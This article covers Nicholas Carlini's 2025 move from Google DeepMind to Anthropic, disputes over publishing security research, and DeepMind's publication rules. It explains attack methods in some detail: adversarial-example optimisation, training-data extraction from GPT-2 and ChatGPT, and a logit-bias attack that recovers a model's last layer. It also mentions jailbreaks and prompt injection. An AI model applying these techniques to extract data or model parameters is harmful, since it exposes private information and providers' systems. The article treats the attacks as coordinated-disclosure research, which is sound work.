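# Nicholas Carlini's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic and the limits on publishing security research

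## Carlini's research at Google and the 2021 dispute over a paper

Nicholas Carlini is a computer-security researcher who devises attacks on machine-learning systems and publishes them so that others can fix the flaws. On 5 March 2025 he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, to spend a year at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that DeepMind's leadership no longer supported the kind of security and privacy research he liked to do.

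Carlini had joined Google Brain, then Google's own AI research group, straight after completing his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018. He describes his work as combining machine learning and computer security, and most of it consists of attacks. That makes it more awkward for an employer than most AI research, such as a paper on a better image classifier, because his papers tend to describe flaws in commercial systems, sometimes the employer's own. Other researchers need the details of those flaws to build on his work.

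### Adversarial examples

His first well-known result, from Berkeley, concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. In 2016 a promising defence was "defensive distillation", which involves training one network in the usual way, then training a second to copy the first one's output probabilities instead of the labels. This cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from about 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented stronger attacks that succeeded against distilled networks every time.

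Their method turns the search for an adversarial example into a minimisation problem. In the version that measures change by ordinary Euclidean distance, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and δ is the list of amounts to add to those pixels (the result must stay between 0 and 1, or it is no longer an image). The first term, ‖δ‖², is the sum of the squared changes, so it measures how much the attacker has altered the picture. The second term is a loss f, which measures how far the attacker's chosen class is from winning, multiplied by a positive constant c that sets how much winning matters compared with staying close to the original. The loss is

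f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ among classes i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

where x′ is the altered image, t is the target class, Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, and κ is the margin by which the attacker wants the target to win. With κ = 0, f drops to its floor of zero as soon as the target's score catches up with its strongest rival. After that only the size of the change counts.

Suppose a network has only two classes, cat and dog, and an attacker wants it to classify a picture of a cat as "dog". The comparison below uses invented scores for three candidates, with κ = 0.

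| Candidate | ‖δ‖² | Cat score | Dog score | f | Sum if c = 1 | Sum if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched picture | 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| Small change | 0.05 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Large change | 0.50 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At c = 1, the small change has the lowest sum. It flips the label, and the large change doesn't lower f further because f is already at its minimum. At c = 0.01, the unchanged picture has the lowest sum and the attack fails, because flipping the label now counts for too little. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that still worked. Raising κ to 2 (with c = 1) would favour the large change, whose sum falls to −1.5 against −0.25 for the small one. Attackers raise κ in this way to get a confident misclassification instead of a marginal one.

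Much of the improvement came from the choice of f. The two researchers tried seven candidates and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was the one earlier work had mostly recommended. So distillation had looked strong partly because the attacks on it were weak. The attacker here needs full access to the network's internals, but high-confidence examples built on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one, which relaxes that requirement somewhat. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), the attack later got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

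### Extracting training data from GPT-2

At Google, Carlini turned to privacy. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and it can memorise passages, storing them closely enough to reproduce them. In 2020 many people assumed that large models hardly did this, because they associated memorisation with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training text than on new text, and large models showed little overfitting. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They tried to recover memorised text from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released publicly, using only queries to the model, which is called training-data extraction.

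They began by generating 600,000 text samples of 256 tokens each, in three batches of 200,000. The first batch started without a prompt, the second used extra randomness in the opening tokens to get more variety, and the third started from snippets of five to ten tokens taken from the web.

Next they ranked the samples by signs of memorisation. The basic sign is low perplexity. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the perplexity is

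exp( −(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ )

A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of one in a hundred. Memorised text should have low perplexity, but so does other predictable text, such as one sentence repeated over and over, and perplexity alone performed poorly. The researchers got much better results by comparing it with a second measure, for instance from a smaller version of GPT-2 or from zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so a passage that is highly predictable to GPT-2 but that zlib cannot compress much is more likely to be memorised.

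The team then checked 1,800 samples for memorised text, taking 100 highly ranked samples from each of the eighteen combinations of three generation methods and six ranking methods. The researchers searched the web by hand for exact matches, and GPT-2's creators at OpenAI then looked for those matches in the training data. They confirmed 604 distinct memorised examples, about a third of the candidates. In the best combination, the share was 67%.

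Much of the extracted text was news, error logs and software licences. But 46 examples named private or public individuals outside news stories, 32 contained contact details, and one gave a person's full name, address, email, phone and fax numbers. Some of the strings each appeared in only one document in the training set. Larger models memorised more. In one test, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 reproduced over eighteen times as much as the 124-million-parameter version.

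The figure of about 600 is a minimum. Carlini (2025) writes in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that the team checked only 1,800 candidates and stopped once it had made the privacy point, so people who have since quoted the figure as the total are mistaken.

The team took steps to limit harm. They chose GPT-2 because its training text came from public web pages, got permission from the person whose partly masked details appear in the paper, and told OpenAI what they had found. The dispute over the paper began inside Google.

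### The lawyers' edits

Google tightened its internal approval process for research papers in 2020. Android Central's *Google wanted AI researchers to 'strike a positive tone' on the company* dates the change to June. Reuters made the change public that December in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, which drew on internal documents and interviews. A new "sensitive topics" review required researchers to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. According to Business Recorder's copy of the Reuters story, the review covered dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

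Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. Jeff Dean, who ran the research division, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three is a small share of that, but it includes only the cases reporters could establish from outside the company.

One of the three was the extraction paper. On 8 February 2021 Carlini sent an email of about 1,200 words to hundreds of colleagues. Reuters obtained it and described it in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Carlini called company lawyers' edits "deeply insidious". He wrote that the lawyers had required the authors to replace "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". The authors also had to delete references to Google technology, the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content,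 and the words "breach" and "sensitive", he wrote. When academics call something worrying and a lawyer makes them soften it, he told his colleagues, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in".

Google disputed this, telling Reuters that it had no objection to the paper's subject and that its lawyers were not trying to control the tone. It said the lawyers had found some legal terms used inaccurately and had edited the paper thoroughly as a result. Carlini did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, so his email is the only source for the list of edits.

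Google's explanation covers only some of these changes. "Breach" has a legal meaning, "sensitive" has a specific meaning in privacy law, and a lawyer could reasonably worry about a company's own employees putting their names to a statement about leaked copyrighted work. But neither "concerns" nor "considerations" is a legal term, and swapping them changes only how bad the finding sounds. Deleting references to Google technology doesn't correct terminology either. A cautious legal department might want all of these changes to protect the company in future lawsuits, but that purpose is closer to Carlini's description than to Google's.

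The copyright finding became public anyway, in a December 2020 blog post titled *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?*. OpenMined's *Scrambling Memorized Info in GPT-2* credits the post to four of the paper's co-authors, Eric Wallace, Florian Tramèr, Matthew Jagielski and Ariel Herbert-Voss, none of whom gave Google as an affiliation in the paper. AIhub's 2021 reprint of the post openly lists copyright infringement among the problems that memorisation raises. The post also showed GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, reproducing a full page of a Harry Potter novel, as the software developer Simon Willison recalled in a note on it. Google's lawyers could edit what Google's employees signed, but they had no such control over collaborators at Stanford, Berkeley, Northeastern or OpenAI.

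The June 2021 revision of the paper, however, contains several of the words on Carlini's list and mentions a Google product. In it, Carlini and colleagues write of "ethical concerns" and "the dangers of memorization", describe some of the extracted examples as "potentially-sensitive", and give Gmail's autocomplete model as an example of one trained on private messages. Google may have relented after the email, or the edits may only ever have applied to an earlier version. Reuters' account stops in February and doesn't settle the question.

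By then Google had a wider dispute with its AI researchers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, had left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, which the company disputed. In February it dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called violations of its conduct and security rules, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*. At a staff meeting that month, executives promised to reform the review before July, according to a recording obtained by Reuters. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said that teams were testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. These promises concerned procedure,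 and Reuters did not report anyone at the meeting promising to keep lawyers away from a paper's wording.

### Two papers after the merger

In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. Carlini's complaint in 2025 was about the merged laboratory's leadership. The 2021 dispute happened before those leaders had authority over him, so the merger can't fully explain the friction between his research and Google's reviewers. The merged laboratory also approved substantial attack papers, though Carlini later wrote that approval had become considerably harder to get.

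Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) returned to training-data extraction in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, this time against ChatGPT. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output belonged to passages of 50 tokens or more that also appeared word for word in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The researchers suspected that alignment, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, was hiding memorised text that the model still held. They found a type of prompt that made the model stop responding like an assistant and emit training data at about 150 times the earlier rate. For $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised examples. Their estimate that an attacker with more money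 could extract about a gigabyte is much less certain, because it relies on the growth curve of a different model.

The team followed coordinated disclosure, the custom in computer security of telling the maker of a flawed system first and publishing after an agreed time, often 90 days. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, notified OpenAI on 30 August, waited the 90 days, and published at the end of November. Other people had come across the same odd behaviour in early August without realising that the output was training data. That gives some support for publishing, because the researchers' silence would not have kept the behaviour secret for long.

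The other paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), recovered part of the models themselves. The last layer of a language model is a table of numbers that converts an internal state of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is a few thousand. The list of scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, and someone who collects enough lists can work out h and, up to a change of coordinates, the table. Companies kept such details secret. The researchers found that h was 1,024 for OpenAI's older model ada and 2,048 for babbage, and they extracted the complete last layer of each, for about $4 and $12 respectively. They obtained h for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000 and chose not to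 do it.

This was one layer out of many, and the team saw no immediate practical use for it, but it was surprising that anyone could take exact parameters from a commercial model at all. The team gave its timetable in an accompanying post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had the idea in 2020, saw in October 2023 that it would work on real products, built a test version in November and sent out notices in December. Google changed its service after the usual 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out that month. OpenAI had approved the experiments before they were run. The researchers withheld the gpt-3.5-turbo sizes at OpenAI's request, and they deleted the data they had taken.

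Nine of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the paper lists Google's own PaLM-2 among the vulnerable models. So as late as March 2024, a researcher there could publish a flaw in a Google product, at least once Google had fixed it. Carlini and his colleagues argued that the vulnerability existed whether or not anyone reported it, and another group had found it independently. The argument against publishing is that it also helps attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves. Coordinated disclosure only partly answers this objection, by giving the defender time to respond before the flaw becomes public.

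This restraint is rather different from the one Carlini had complained of in 2021. The delay ends on a set date and lasts about half as long as the six-month embargo that Google DeepMind later reportedly placed on some papers. The researchers withhold specific information, here the size of two models. The affected company gets time to fix the problem but no control over whether the researchers call their finding worrying.

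The models in these papers are now out of date. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and OpenAI had already retired ada and babbage when the 2024 paper appeared. The weaknesses have lasted longer, though the evidence for this varies. In March 2025 Carlini was still writing that even aligned production models output memorised training data, but he was relying on the ChatGPT experiment, and he acknowledged that future models might be smaller and memorise less. The repairs to the last-layer flaw made the attack considerably more expensive but did not rule it out. In August 2026 Willison's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* described a new paper in which researchers used a separate flaw to recover the hidden reasoning of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their method included a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. Jailbreaks are the closest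 equivalent in language models to the adversarial examples of 2016.

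## The March 2025 post and the reactions to it

*Career Update* is a much shortened version of a document that Carlini had sent to his colleagues, with a new section on his plans. He began by writing that Google Brain had been a dream job and that in 2018 no other place was as good for open research. He thought this had changed, especially since Brain merged into DeepMind, and he blamed DeepMind's leadership. He explicitly excluded his colleagues and day-to-day managers from this criticism and said they had supported him in every way possible.

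Carlini expected outsiders to be surprised, because he had kept publishing. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast released a week earlier, host Nathan Labenz had counted 21 papers from 2024 on Carlini's Google Scholar page. Carlini wrote that he had produced his papers only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". If so, the number of papers is poor evidence of how strict the rules were, since it shows only what one determined and well-known researcher could get past them. A newer colleague might have dropped the same paper at the first refusal without anyone outside knowing.

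### Two beliefs about publication

Carlini traced the disagreement to two beliefs that he thought the leadership didn't share. One is that the science of security and of flaws in machine learning should be open by default. He argued that researchers still have a lot to learn about these flaws and not much time, so they need to learn from one another.

The history of adversarial examples both supports and complicates this argument. In remarks that Willison quoted in September 2024, Carlini said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years and had made very limited progress. Open research did not solve the problem, but it did expose defences that failed, such as defensive distillation, and this required someone to publish an attack. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that people who already know a system is easy to break are not going to write papers about it. If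 companies also keep their own researchers' attacks private, defenders elsewhere may go on relying on defences that don't work.

The phrase "by default" allows exceptions. Carlini listed none in the post, but he plainly accepts some, since in earlier disclosures he had waited 90 days and withheld details.

Carlini also argued that authors should write scientific papers for scientists, without the exaggeration of a press release or the hedging of a legal brief. He had made this complaint in his 2021 email about Google's lawyers, and now stated it as a general principle. It is separate from his belief in openness, because a company could approve every security paper but soften each one, or refuse half of them and leave the rest as written. Carlini thought DeepMind's leaders were wrong about both, and he no longer felt able to do the work he considered most important.

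### What Carlini left out

Carlini had given his colleagues more detail about his complaint, including ways the leadership could improve its process, but he saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing the specifics. The post therefore doesn't describe a blocked or delayed paper, cite a particular rule, or name anyone who made a decision.

A reader can still infer that the friction over approval of security and privacy papers was serious enough for Carlini, who knew the process first-hand, to leave a job he otherwise liked. A reader can also infer that it probably affected both the release and the wording of papers, and that the obstacle lay above his direct managers.

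DeepMind may never have stopped one of his papers outright. Forcing his way through could mean that he argued until the reviewers gave in, went over their heads, or ignored a rule, and each of these would reflect differently on the company. The leaders' objections could have been commercial, legal or about safety. Worry that a paper would help attackers is a better reason for delay than worry that it would make Gemini look bad, but an author waiting for approval might experience the two in much the same way. It is also unclear whether other teams had similar trouble.

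The strength of the complaint also varies within the post. In an aside, Carlini acknowledged how privileged he was to be able to leave an otherwise fantastic job because he found it "mildly annoying" that the leadership wouldn't let him do what he thought was "100% optimal". He was being self-deprecating, at a time when many people were struggling to find work, and he added that people with this privilege have a responsibility to use it. Still, the aside is a reason not to read the post as an account of outright censorship.

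Carlini's silence about the specifics doesn't contradict his principles, because he had argued for openness about the science of security, not about disputes between employees and managers. But it meant there was no specific charge for DeepMind to answer or outsiders to check.

### Why he chose Anthropic

Carlini had spent several months deciding whether to join Anthropic, start a security nonprofit, or apply for a university post. The nonprofit was a serious prospect, with several potential funders and much of the logistics worked out. He considered the university only briefly.

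He chose Anthropic mainly because a researcher at a company that trains large models can influence their design before release. The attack on the last layer of production models shows why that matters. OpenAI and Google gave customers the probabilities of only the few most likely next tokens, so an attacker could not read the full list of scores directly. But they also offered a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower any token's score (by up to 100 in OpenAI's case) to make the model use that token more or less often.

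This setting made the attack possible. Suppose the attacker picks two unlikely tokens and boosts both by the same large amount, so that both appear among the likeliest. Each token's reported log-probability is then its raw score z, plus the boost, minus a normalising term that is the same for both. Subtracting one from the other leaves

log p₁ − log p₂ = z₁ − z₂

If the two log-probabilities are −0.47 and −0.97, the first token's raw score is 0.5 higher than the second's. The attacker can rebuild the list of scores, up to a constant, by comparing other tokens with the same reference token, and can then work out the model's width.

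Carlini and colleagues pointed out that providers that had never offered logit bias, including Anthropic, were not vulnerable. Google and OpenAI had to fix products that customers were already using, but a security researcher involved in the original design might have prevented the attack.

Carlini's second reason was that he is better at doing technical work than at advising others. He had told Cognitive Revolution that he tried to spend at least half his time on papers he was driving technically. Of his 21 papers from 2024, he thought of perhaps three as his own, meaning he had run the experiments and could account for every sentence. On many of the others he attended weekly meetings, helped with the writing and directed some experiments, much as a professor advises students. Academia or a nonprofit would have required more of this advising, and he felt he lacked many of the skills for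 it.

Anthropic was also the easiest choice to reverse. If it turned out to be terrible, Carlini could leave after two months and nobody else would be worse off. At a nonprofit or university, he would have wanted to commit for at least two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

These reasons have little to do with the freedom to publish, which a university or his own nonprofit would presumably have given him more of. They also don't explain why he chose Anthropic in particular, since any company training large models, including Google DeepMind, could in principle have offered influence, technical work and an easy exit. He preferred Anthropic because of his judgement of the people there and their views on publishing.

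### Joining another AI company

Carlini himself raised the objection that he was leaving one company because it had got in the way of his research, only to join another. He replied that what matters is what the people in a company want and what its processes make easy or hard, since a company itself doesn't want anything. He had spent well over twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers, and they had consistently told him that they wanted to improve the safety of the whole field. As far as he could tell, they also shared his philosophy on publishing security research.

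His many conversations are better evidence about the people at Anthropic than about its processes. He said that his colleagues and managers at DeepMind were excellent too, but that their support had not been enough. The co-founders' views should therefore count for much more than the junior researchers'. Everyone he spoke to also presumably knew that he was thinking of joining.

Carlini hedged his confidence. He acknowledged that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances, which he did not describe. Asked by an imaginary reader whether he trusted Anthropic completely, he answered "Absolutely not". He committed himself for only a year, after which he might do independent research, join a university or stay. (Willison was still writing about him as one of Anthropic's people in June 2026.)

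If Carlini went on to publish freely at Anthropic, this might reflect the special treatment promised to a famous recruit, and so might be weak evidence of the rules for everyone else.

The one-year limit also reflected his uncertainty about AI. He did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all intellectual work, within two or three years. But he was very uncertain about this and wrote that he should completely rethink his plans if it began to look possible. Two weeks later he published an essay on the future of AI, which Willison quoted at length. He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they improved only at an ordinary, gradual pace.

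### Safety research and product work

According to Carlini, people at Anthropic considered training the best models and designing products important but not research, so the company did not publish that work. They thought safety, however, should not be a competitive advantage, because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how, so Anthropic treated it as research and published it. He added that every company also needs staff who build known good practice into the product, and that these staff need not publish, even though they work on security.

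This rule is easy to apply to a study of jailbreaks or a recipe that makes a model better at coding, but harder to apply to the last-layer attack. The attack exposes a flaw in commercial products, which under the rule is a reason to publish it. But it also reveals a model's width, which often correlates with the total number of parameters, and companies keep such details secret. Carlini and colleagues noted that this secrecy is commonly justified by competition, because the models are expensive to train, and by safety, because attackers do better against a model they know more about. OpenAI had given both reasons for GPT-4. If the safety argument is right, even an outsider with no interest in the company's profits has some reason to keep the width secret.

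In 2024 the team dealt with this by publishing the method but withholding the gpt-3.5-turbo widths. Other scientists lost little, because they could check the method on open models whose widths are public. The team had tested it on six such models and come within one of the true width for five. For the sixth, the small version of GPT-2, the attack gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

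The disclosure agreement with OpenAI can explain why the team published babbage's width but withheld gpt-3.5-turbo's. Carlini's distinction between research and product work can't, because the two widths are the same kind of fact.

This solution won't always be available. If a flaw depended on an unusual feature of a company's design, nobody could explain the attack without describing the feature. The 2024 case was also easier because the withheld numbers were OpenAI's, and only one of the fourteen authors worked there. A researcher at Anthropic who found a similar flaw in Claude would need approval from an employer whose secrets were at stake.

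Google was in roughly that position with PaLM-2. The 2024 paper's abstract gives widths only for OpenAI's models. The accompanying post doesn't explain why, and the authors may not have measured PaLM-2's. In cases like these, a lot depends on who decides whether a paper can be published, and Carlini did not explain how Anthropic would decide.

### Reactions

The post seems to have attracted little public comment from named people in the field. Willison linked to it the same evening and described the move as driven "partly" by frustration at the difficulty Carlini had publishing after the merger. "Partly" is fair, because much of the post is about influence over models. Willison also quoted Carlini's closing appeal for organisations to work together because none could solve the safety problems alone, but did not take a side between Carlini and DeepMind.

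Neither DeepMind nor any named researcher there appears to have replied publicly, though a short reply on social media would be easy to miss.

About a month later, a pseudonymous forum user, cqsyf (2025), wrote in *What DeepMind's 6-Month Paper Embargo Tells Us About Big Tech's AI Future* that Carlini had cited a loss of academic freedom as a core reason for leaving. Carlini had not used that phrase, and had complained more narrowly about the approval of security and privacy papers. The forum post is weak evidence of wider opinion, but it shows how quickly a reader could connect his departure with that week's press reports of a six-month embargo at DeepMind, even though he had not mentioned an embargo.

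## Publication rules and published research at DeepMind and its rivals

Less than four weeks after Carlini's post, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy meant to protect the company's edge in AI. Nolan (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and that work exposing weaknesses in products had become particularly hard to publish. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals for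 a paper.

The seven scientists made Carlini's account more believable by describing specific rules, which he had not done. But they were anonymous, and some may have worked with him, so the two accounts may not be entirely independent.

DeepMind did not deny changing its policy, but said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. According to *Shifting Tides*, a post on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us that summarizes the newspaper's report, DeepMind also argued that researchers wasted less effort under the new process because they learned early which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The number of papers doesn't answer the complaint, since Carlini had also published a great deal, but by his own account only by forcing his papers through.

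### Commercial secrets and security flaws

Much of what the scientists described has little to do with Carlini's complaint. The embargo applied to "strategic" work, methods that a competitor could copy. Márquez reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that one current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design it described. Outside criticism was also mostly about openness in general. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she doubted DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily.

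Carlini accepted that Anthropic did not publish how it trained its models. A laboratory could embargo every paper on training methods and still publish every attack its security team devised.

Carlini's complaint is closer to what three former DeepMind scientists described to the newspaper. They said the company was reluctant to release studies showing Gemini's weaknesses against rivals such as GPT-4, and DeepMind reportedly blocked one such comparison. Publishing a poor result against a competitor does not help attackers, because it does not reveal a security flaw. The motive for withholding it is to protect the company's image, which Carlini had also suspected was the reason for the lawyers' edits in 2021.

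The most relevant report is that DeepMind blocked research on vulnerabilities in other companies' models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind did this in some cases to avoid appearing "hostile", while joshuaberkowitz.us mentions a single paper, about ChatGPT. Both accounts are second-hand. DeepMind responded that it follows responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure.

That would justify delaying the paper by perhaps 90 days, but not refusing to publish it. Nasr and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, had published a flaw in ChatGPT in November 2023 after a wait of that length, so the company already had a way to release this kind of paper. If DeepMind only delayed the later paper, its reply is adequate. If it blocked the paper permanently because publishing might look hostile, it did what Carlini complained of, and other researchers lost a finding about a widely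 used product.

DeepMind did not ban all security papers, however. After Gemini 2.5 launched in late March 2025, its Security and Privacy Research team published work on attacks that insert malicious instructions into the material a model reads. SecurityBrief UK reported the team's statement that "no model is completely immune". The team also described training Gemini to ignore such instructions, which lowered the attacks' success rate with little effect on normal tasks. A company can more comfortably publish a problem that it has at least partly solved. Some of Carlini's attacks have no good defence, so publishing them would be a harder test of the rules. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) also promised joint publications with the UK's AI Security Institute as part of a partnership that includes security research.

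*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) mentions in passing that safety researchers at DeepMind seemed to report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is one person's summary of what some acquaintances said, but it came nine months after the newspaper's report and suggests that the trouble extended beyond commercially valuable methods and beyond Carlini.

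Few people have said such things under their own names, and their contracts may be part of the reason. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that staff at DeepMind in London were protesting against a clause that forbids them to disparage the company, which many had signed as a condition of employment. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of it. The clause applies even after people leave. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google said that it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff and had begun removing it from new contracts, but it had not changed the old ones. The clause restricts criticism of Google rather than scientific papers, so it is not evidence about publication review. But because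 of it, the shortage of named witnesses is weak evidence of how many people agreed with Carlini.

### Departures from DeepMind

If the rules were as frustrating as Carlini suggested, other researchers might have left too. In August 2026, Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the movement of technical staff, gave Fortune figures based on public information about 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. The figures exclude managers, interns and non-technical staff.

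In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal. That is plausible, but the figures can't establish it. A ratio of arrivals to departures can fall because more people leave or because fewer are hired. If a laboratory hires 120 people while ten leave, its ratio is 12. The ratio drops to 2 if 60 people leave, but also if hiring falls to 20 and departures stay at ten. Strict publication rules could have either effect, and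 so could a hiring freeze or a richer competitor.

Much else changed between those two dates. The first is just after the merger with Google Brain. DeepMind then reorganised around Gemini, and rivals began offering researchers very large sums. The three current and two former employees who spoke to Fortune blamed departures on aggressive recruitment with cash-heavy offers, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and were suddenly asked to build products.

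The turn to products could have caused both the publication rules and the departures, so its effect is especially hard to separate from that of the rules. A company that depends on Gemini's sales has more reason to guard its methods, and its researchers have less time for open-ended science, even if they are allowed to publish it.

Zeki's breakdown by specialism is also inconclusive. People who worked on language models and on systems that also handle images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of new recruits. An embargo on generative-AI papers would affect these people most, but they are also the people rivals most want to hire. Anthropic hired a quarter of the leavers partly because it was growing so fast. Its research and engineering staff had increased by about 152% a year since 2022.

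Individual accounts are better evidence of why people left. One of the newspaper's anonymous sources said being unable to publish was a "career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left directly because of it. So the rules probably drove out some researchers, as they did Carlini, but nobody outside the company knows how many. Others left for different reasons. Kanchwala reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned in 2026 after raising concerns about safety and the pace of AI development. Another research scientist wrote in Transformer about quitting over Google's deal with the Pentagon.

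### Counting published papers

Counts of published research do not rely on anonymous sources. The broadest, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used keywords and then a language model to classify 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. They split the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

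On this measure, Google and DeepMind together produced 969 papers on generative AI, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. About 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. Privacy and security, Carlini's field, was a visible part of DeepMind's output. But these totals cover more than five years, most of which preceded the rules the newspaper described.

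Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in publications on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at DeepMind. They suggested that DeepMind might be publishing less for competitive reasons, but they cited the Financial Times for this, so their paper is not independent evidence of the motive. They also found notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no such competitive reason to withhold research. Something else, perhaps delays in adding recent papers to the database, may therefore explain part of DeepMind's fall too.

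*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a smaller comparison, used a program to collect 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model used only the titles to rate how likely each was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. A statistical model then estimated that the share of safety work had risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind, but had shown a "very robust downwards trend" at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

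This may be an artefact of where Anthropic publishes. A reader pointed out that the program had apparently missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. That site had at least fifteen items that the main one did not, including studies of how models pass on hidden traits and how to test models for dishonesty. According to the analysis, the product side of the company may also have become more vocal, which would lower the safety share even if the amount of safety research stayed the same. Papers in an index also differ in kind from posts on a company's front page, so comparisons of the three companies' levels are even less informative than comparisons of their trends.

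Another count also puts DeepMind ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. DeepMind researchers were authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. DeepMind led 42 of the papers, slightly fewer than MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers (48), and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46). The count leaves out the reports and blog posts in which much safety research appears, so it too probably undercounts Anthropic.

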